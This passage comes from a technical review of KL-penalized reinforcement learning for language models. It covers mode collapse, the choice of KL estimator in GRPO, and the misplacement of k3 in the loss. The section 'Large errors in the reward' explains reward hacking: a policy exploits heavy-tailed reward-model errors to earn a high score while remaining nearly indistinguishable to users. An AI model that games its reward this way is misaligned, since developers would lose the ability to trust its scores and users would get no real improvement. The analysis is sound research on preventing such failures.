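Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different explanation, which concerns the path of training instead of its target. They consider a policy with one raw score per answer that maximizes average reward in very small steps. For any two answers i and j,

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

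where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, here meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, so answers that are already common gain faster.

For the two correct answers with probabilities of 30% and 2%, the average reward is 0.32 and both advantages are 0.68. The right side is 0.20 − 0.01, so the common answer becomes more likely relative to the rare one, although their rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. But exponential growth requires the advantages to stay roughly constant. With right-or-wrong rewards, they shrink toward zero as wrong answers disappear, so the ratio grows more and more slowly.

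They say their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, but its objective has no KL term. A KL penalty subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each answer's reward, which discourages answers that have become more likely than under the reference model. The effect is weak when β is small. At β = 0.01, an answer that has become ten times as likely has only 0.023 subtracted from its reward, a difference that sampling noise can easily hide. The penalized objective can therefore have an optimum with varied answers that training is unlikely to find.

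Their remedy divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the current group of samples. If 15 of 16 samples reach one correct outcome and the other sample reaches a different correct outcome, the rewards become about 1.07 and 16. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four. Like MARA, this method aims to give equally good outcomes equal probability, but it counts outcomes instead of complete texts, so strange wordings of the same answer don't each get a separate share.

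Other results also suggest that optimization is partly to blame:

- **Collapse when the family is large enough.** Dymetman repeated the three-digit experiment with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the reference model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the outcome depended on the path.
- **Collapse onto the wrong answer.** In GX-Chen's task with the numbers 1 and 2, the original model preferred 1, and the exact optimum would keep that preference. Most runs that collapsed chose 1, but not all of them did. The target can't explain a policy that gives only 2.
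- **Sudden loss of accuracy.** *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports that accuracy fell abruptly late in training in several methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. The objective gives no reward for becoming less accurate, so the cause probably lies in training.

The last work also proves that when the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimum under a KL penalty puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. This is the earlier case of unequal rewards, applied to whole strategies instead of single responses.

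*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) again blames reverse KL for mode collapse. Its method, DMPO, gives each solution in a sampled group a target probability proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature, and trains the policy to match that distribution. On a set of hard combinatorial problems, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a reference standard, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

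In the DMPO paper's derivation, GRPO corresponds to a temperature of zero, where the target is already a single best solution, so forward KL to that target would collapse too. DMPO changes the target as well as the divergence, and in practice it minimizes a squared error instead of forward KL. Its success therefore doesn't show that the direction of KL caused the collapse.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. With graded rewards and a small β, the target distribution itself is concentrated, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target is as varied as the reference model's correct answers, so the loss of diversity must come from a limited policy family or from training.

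Preference data could also reduce variety. Suppose raters slightly favor familiar wording, so that the learned reward includes 0.1 × log π_ref(y). At β = 0.1, this term squares the reference probabilities in the target distribution, and a ratio of 15 to 1 between equally good answers becomes 225 to 1. Even exact optimization of the KL-regularized objective would then reduce variety, because the learned reward includes the raters' preference for familiar wording.

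### Large errors in the reward

The penalty is also meant to prevent reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty succeeds depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Errors are light-tailed if large ones become rare extremely quickly, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

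If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. For example, suppose the reward model overrates a response sampled from the reference model by more than t with probability 1/t². A policy could raise the total probability of these overrated responses to 1/√t and otherwise copy the reference model.

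| Error exceeds | Probability before | Probability after | Reward gained, at least | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | about 100 | 0.128 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01% | about 10,000 | 0.003 |

From each row of the table to the next, the reward rises while the divergence falls. A user would notice almost no change, since at least 99% of responses are unchanged. Increasing β doesn't help, because the penalty in the last row is tiny for any reasonable β. If the errors followed a standard bell curve, the change in the middle row would require about 500 million nats of divergence, and the penalty would outweigh the gain in reward.

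When errors in the reward are light-tailed, optimization can still improve true quality. If error and true quality follow independent standard normal distributions, the optimum raises the mean of each by 1/β, so half of the gain in measured reward is real. Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to find text that reward models score very highly, and the tails they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that errors in future sources of reward may not be light-tailed.

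The extreme result is weaker in practice because a real reward model has a highest possible score, at least for responses of limited length, and developers can clip its output. Training would also need about a trillion samples to encounter one of the responses in the middle row by chance. But the penalty can fail even without heavy tails. A response with reference probability q gets half of the probability in the target distribution once its reward exceeds that of all the others by about β log(1/q). For a one-in-a-trillion response, a reward error of about 2.8 is enough at β = 0.1, and about 0.28 is enough at β = 0.01.

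A reward model's errors can also depend on true quality. If the model overrates long answers and people find them tedious, optimizing its score can lower true quality even when its errors are light-tailed. The over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF therefore doesn't require heavy-tailed errors.

χPO's chi-squared penalty would be much harder to evade. For the policy in the middle row, the chi-squared divergence from the reference model is about a million, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02.

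### Which reading exposed the problems

The Bayesian reading, or at least its focus on a target distribution, helped researchers see the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues analyze the objective with tools from variational inference and urge developers to choose a target directly instead of relying on intuitions about penalties. Dymetman calls the distribution-matching view essential for understanding where the method fails. Both credit the formulation, and savings in compute or convenient software do not explain their analyses. But the ratio between two responses' probabilities can be derived just as quickly from the fact that reward minus penalty is equal for every response at the optimum. Sinha and colleagues found their mechanism by studying how reward maximization changes a policy, and the target alone would not have revealed that mechanism.

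Taking the words "prior" and "posterior" literally should have made researchers suspicious. At β = 0.01, the evidence counts 100 times over, so a statistician would expect an overconfident posterior. The problem is clearer with heavy-tailed errors, which make Z infinite for every β, so the posterior doesn't exist.

The word "prior," taken loosely, can reassure readers because it suggests something that keeps its influence, and Korbak and colleagues presented the penalty as what prevents collapse. Their translation into Bayesian terms also requires rewards to have an upper limit, which excludes heavy-tailed rewards by assumption.

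It is harder to show that the vocabulary misled anyone. Juneja and colleagues drew the most reassuring conclusion using game theory and Lagrange multipliers, without calling anything a prior or a posterior. They had the same formula as GX-Chen and colleagues and had noted its behavior at small β, but they asked only whether each probability was above zero.

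## Equal estimates of the KL penalty with unequal gradients

Training code can only estimate the KL penalty from responses sampled from the policy. Several estimates are correct on average, but they don't all push the policy in the right direction, as many developers assumed they would. Readers can check this by hand using an example with two responses and one parameter.

### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post by one of PPO's inventors, compares three ways to estimate the reverse KL divergence from a single response y sampled from the policy. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

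k1 = −log w,

k2 = ½(log w)²,

k3 = w − 1 − log w.

k1 comes straight from the definition of KL, so it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true value. But it is noisy and often negative, although KL itself never is. k2 is never negative and less noisy, but biased. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. The average of w over the policy's samples is 1, so the addition changes nothing on average, but it cancels much of the noise and keeps the estimate from going below zero.

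Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. k2's bias was 0.2% in that case, but 25% when the true KL was 0.5. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2. The post is about measuring KL, which is often just a diagnostic in reinforcement learning, and it doesn't discuss gradients.

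### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

J can be written as a reward minus a penalty or as the average of one modified reward, and developers have implemented both forms. Some put the penalty in the reward, subtracting the estimate from the response's score and treating the result as a fixed number during training. Others put the penalty in the loss, where the software differentiates the estimate and treats the sampled response as fixed.

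A change in the policy alters both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs, so the full gradient has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)].

Putting the KL estimate in the loss computes only the first part, and putting it in the reward computes only the second. For the three estimators in the loss, the first part is as follows.

- **k1:** ∇k1 = ∇log π(y). Its average is Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0, because the probabilities always add up to one. k1 in the loss therefore adds noise and no penalty. It also follows that k1 in the reward gives the whole reverse KL gradient, E[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π].
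- **k2:** ∇k2 = log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which averages to the reverse KL gradient. The biased estimate has the correct gradient.
- **k3:** ∇k3 = (1 − w) ∇log π, which averages to −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y). This is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

Tang and Munos (2025) derive these results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and call k3's regularizing effect incidental. This effect comes entirely from w − 1, the term Schulman added to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the estimate unbiased but double the strength of the penalty.

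For a numerical check, suppose the reference model gives responses A and B probabilities of 50% each, and the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The policy's only parameter is A's raw score. A positive gradient means that training lowers this score, bringing the policy back toward the reference model.

| Estimator | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
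|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.22 |
| k2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| k3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

The true KL is 0.19 and its gradient is 0.22. k1 and k3 both give the correct KL value, but when used in the loss, k1 gives no gradient and k3 gives one that is too large. When k3 is used in the reward, its gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty would make A even more likely.

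The size of the error depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference. If the policy gave A a probability of 51%, the reverse and forward gradients would both be 0.010. At 99.9%, the reverse gradient would be 0.007 and the forward gradient 0.499. Most of the forward gradient would then come from B, which the policy picks once in a thousand samples. One sample of B has a gradient of about 500 under k3 and about 6 under k2.

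Using k3 in the loss alongside a reward also changes the optimal policy to the one for a forward KL penalty. Tang and Munos confirmed this in simulations with 100 possible responses, where training with k3 approached that policy instead of the intended one.

Responses with many tokens introduce a second error. Code that puts the penalty in the loss usually differentiates each token's estimate separately, which ignores how an early token can lead to later text that the policy and reference model assign different probabilities. As a result, even k2 gives only part of the gradient for the whole response, and k3 doesn't match the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole responses.

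### How k3 came to be in the loss

Early RLHF systems put k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, moved the penalty into the loss and replaced k1 with k3. It moved the penalty to avoid complicating GRPO's advantage calculation, which compares the rewards of several responses to the same question. In choosing k3, it cited Schulman's post and noted that the estimator is unbiased and always positive.

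Each change had a sensible reason, and moving k1 without replacing it would have made the penalty vanish. The results showed no sign of a fault. With β = 0.04, training raised the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

*Logic-RL* (2025) later adopted both changes, describing k3 as a more stable and reliable measure of divergence. Tang and Munos found such loss-based penalties in two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and in the pseudocode of several papers. The documentation for verl, another training library, instructs GRPO users to turn on the KL loss and links to Schulman's post for help choosing an estimator. One option is k1, which does nothing useful in the loss. EasyDeL uses a default β of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. By the time Lambert wrote a textbook account of GRPO, putting the penalty in the loss was the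 standard implementation.

### Experiments on the placement

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems with k1 or k3 in either place. They tested four values of β from 0.05 to 1 and sampled from the current policy.

| Configuration | Correct gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
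| k1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

These results match the derivation well. When k1 in the loss didn't destabilize training, the Qwen model performed about as well as it did with no penalty. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward, as expected of a penalty that can push the policy away from the reference model.

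Putting k1 in the reward gave better models than putting k3 in the loss, the other stable configuration. For Qwen at β = 0.05, accuracy was 6.2% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, so k3 itself didn't cause the weaker results.

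The size of these gains is harder to interpret. The same β imposes different constraints under the two gradients (0.22 against 0.30 in the two-response example), and lower values of β gave higher accuracy throughout, so part of k1's advantage could come from a weaker penalty. k1 in the reward also accounts for later tokens, so the experiment changes more than the direction of the KL. Shah and colleagues did not test k2, which would have helped separate these causes.

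They also tried asynchronous training, which saves time by using responses generated by slightly older versions of the policy. None of the four configurations has the correct gradient in this setting. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became unstable without a penalty, but using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it.

Moving the penalty back to the reward is not a safe fix for GRPO. Shah and colleagues used a simpler algorithm, RLOO, for their main comparison. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, putting the penalty in the reward made all three models tested collapse. The paper proposes FRPO, which computes the advantage from the original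 rewards and then subtracts β times the sum of k1 over the current and later tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, that each model solved within 16 attempts.

| Qwen3 base model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| 4 billion | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| 30 billion | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |

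The more accurate gradient helped the largest model considerably but not the smaller ones, so a gradient closer to the true one doesn't guarantee a better model.

### When the error mattered little

Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001. Training with k3 in the loss and training with the correct gradient reached similar rewards at the same KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal, as in the 51% case above.

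The error mattered much more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing the KL divergence between them. In this setting, the two models start far apart and there is no reward to balance against the divergence. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 barely reduced it. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced the divergence fastest.

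In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared k2 and k3 while continuing to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B from its best checkpoint. With either estimator, values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed a decline in test accuracy, and β = 1 stopped the model from improving. They note that DeepSeek-R1, which made GRPO famous, used β = 0.001. At that strength, the penalty may have done little to help or hurt the model.

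### Corrections

GRPO's developers corrected the loss in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). They multiply k3 by π/π_old, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. If the policy hasn't changed since then, the ratio equals 1 and the correction leaves the penalty's value unchanged. But the ratio's gradient is ∇log π, which supplies the missing second part. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the resulting gradient is exactly k2's. In the two-response example, the correction adds −0.08 to 0.30, which gives the correct 0.22.

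The DeepSeek team explain that the old gradient put unbounded weight on tokens that were much less likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, which made training noisy and unstable. They also found that training on mathematics often works better with a weak KL penalty or none.

The libraries have changed too. *Paper Index*, a page of TRL's documentation, gives a setting that turns on DeepSeek's correction. A later version of verl's instructions, reproduced in nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, describes options called "k1+" and "k3+", which report the chosen estimate but train with k2's gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) switched to k2, citing Tang and Munos.

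Many users now avoid the problem by default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives β = 0 as the default for GRPO. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives the same default and notes that it saves memory and time because the software doesn't have to load a reference model. These savings are reason enough to drop the penalty, whether or not a developer knows about the gradient.

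### Why the mistake spread

k2 takes no more compute than k3, so compute doesn't explain the original choice of k3. The developers had evidence that k3 was a better estimate and treated it as a better training signal. The notation made it easy to confuse the two. *DeepSeekMath* writes the penalty in the objective as a KL divergence, then defines it by k3's formula. Anyone who translates this into code gets a penalty with the right average value, and the software differentiates it without warning. The older formulation puts the penalty in the reward, which reinforcement learning code already treats as a fixed number, so the question of how to differentiate it hardly arose.

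Projects that adopted GRPO copied its loss along with the reasons given for it, which were true of the estimate's value. Training showed few signs of a problem because k3 in the loss still pulls the policy toward the reference model, and a small β makes the difference hard to see.

The label can also mislead readers interpreting results. Huang and colleagues blame the penalty's failure partly on reverse KL being mode-seeking. But their main results used k3 in the loss, where its gradient at each token is that of forward KL. They got similar results with k2, which suggests that the direction of the penalty was not the main cause of the failure.

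Tang and Munos call the k3 loss a bug, not a design choice, and *Reinforcement Learning* now repeats the recommendation to use k2. But *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which appeared three months after DeepSeek's correction, still justifies k3 in GRPO as unbiased, low-variance and never negative.
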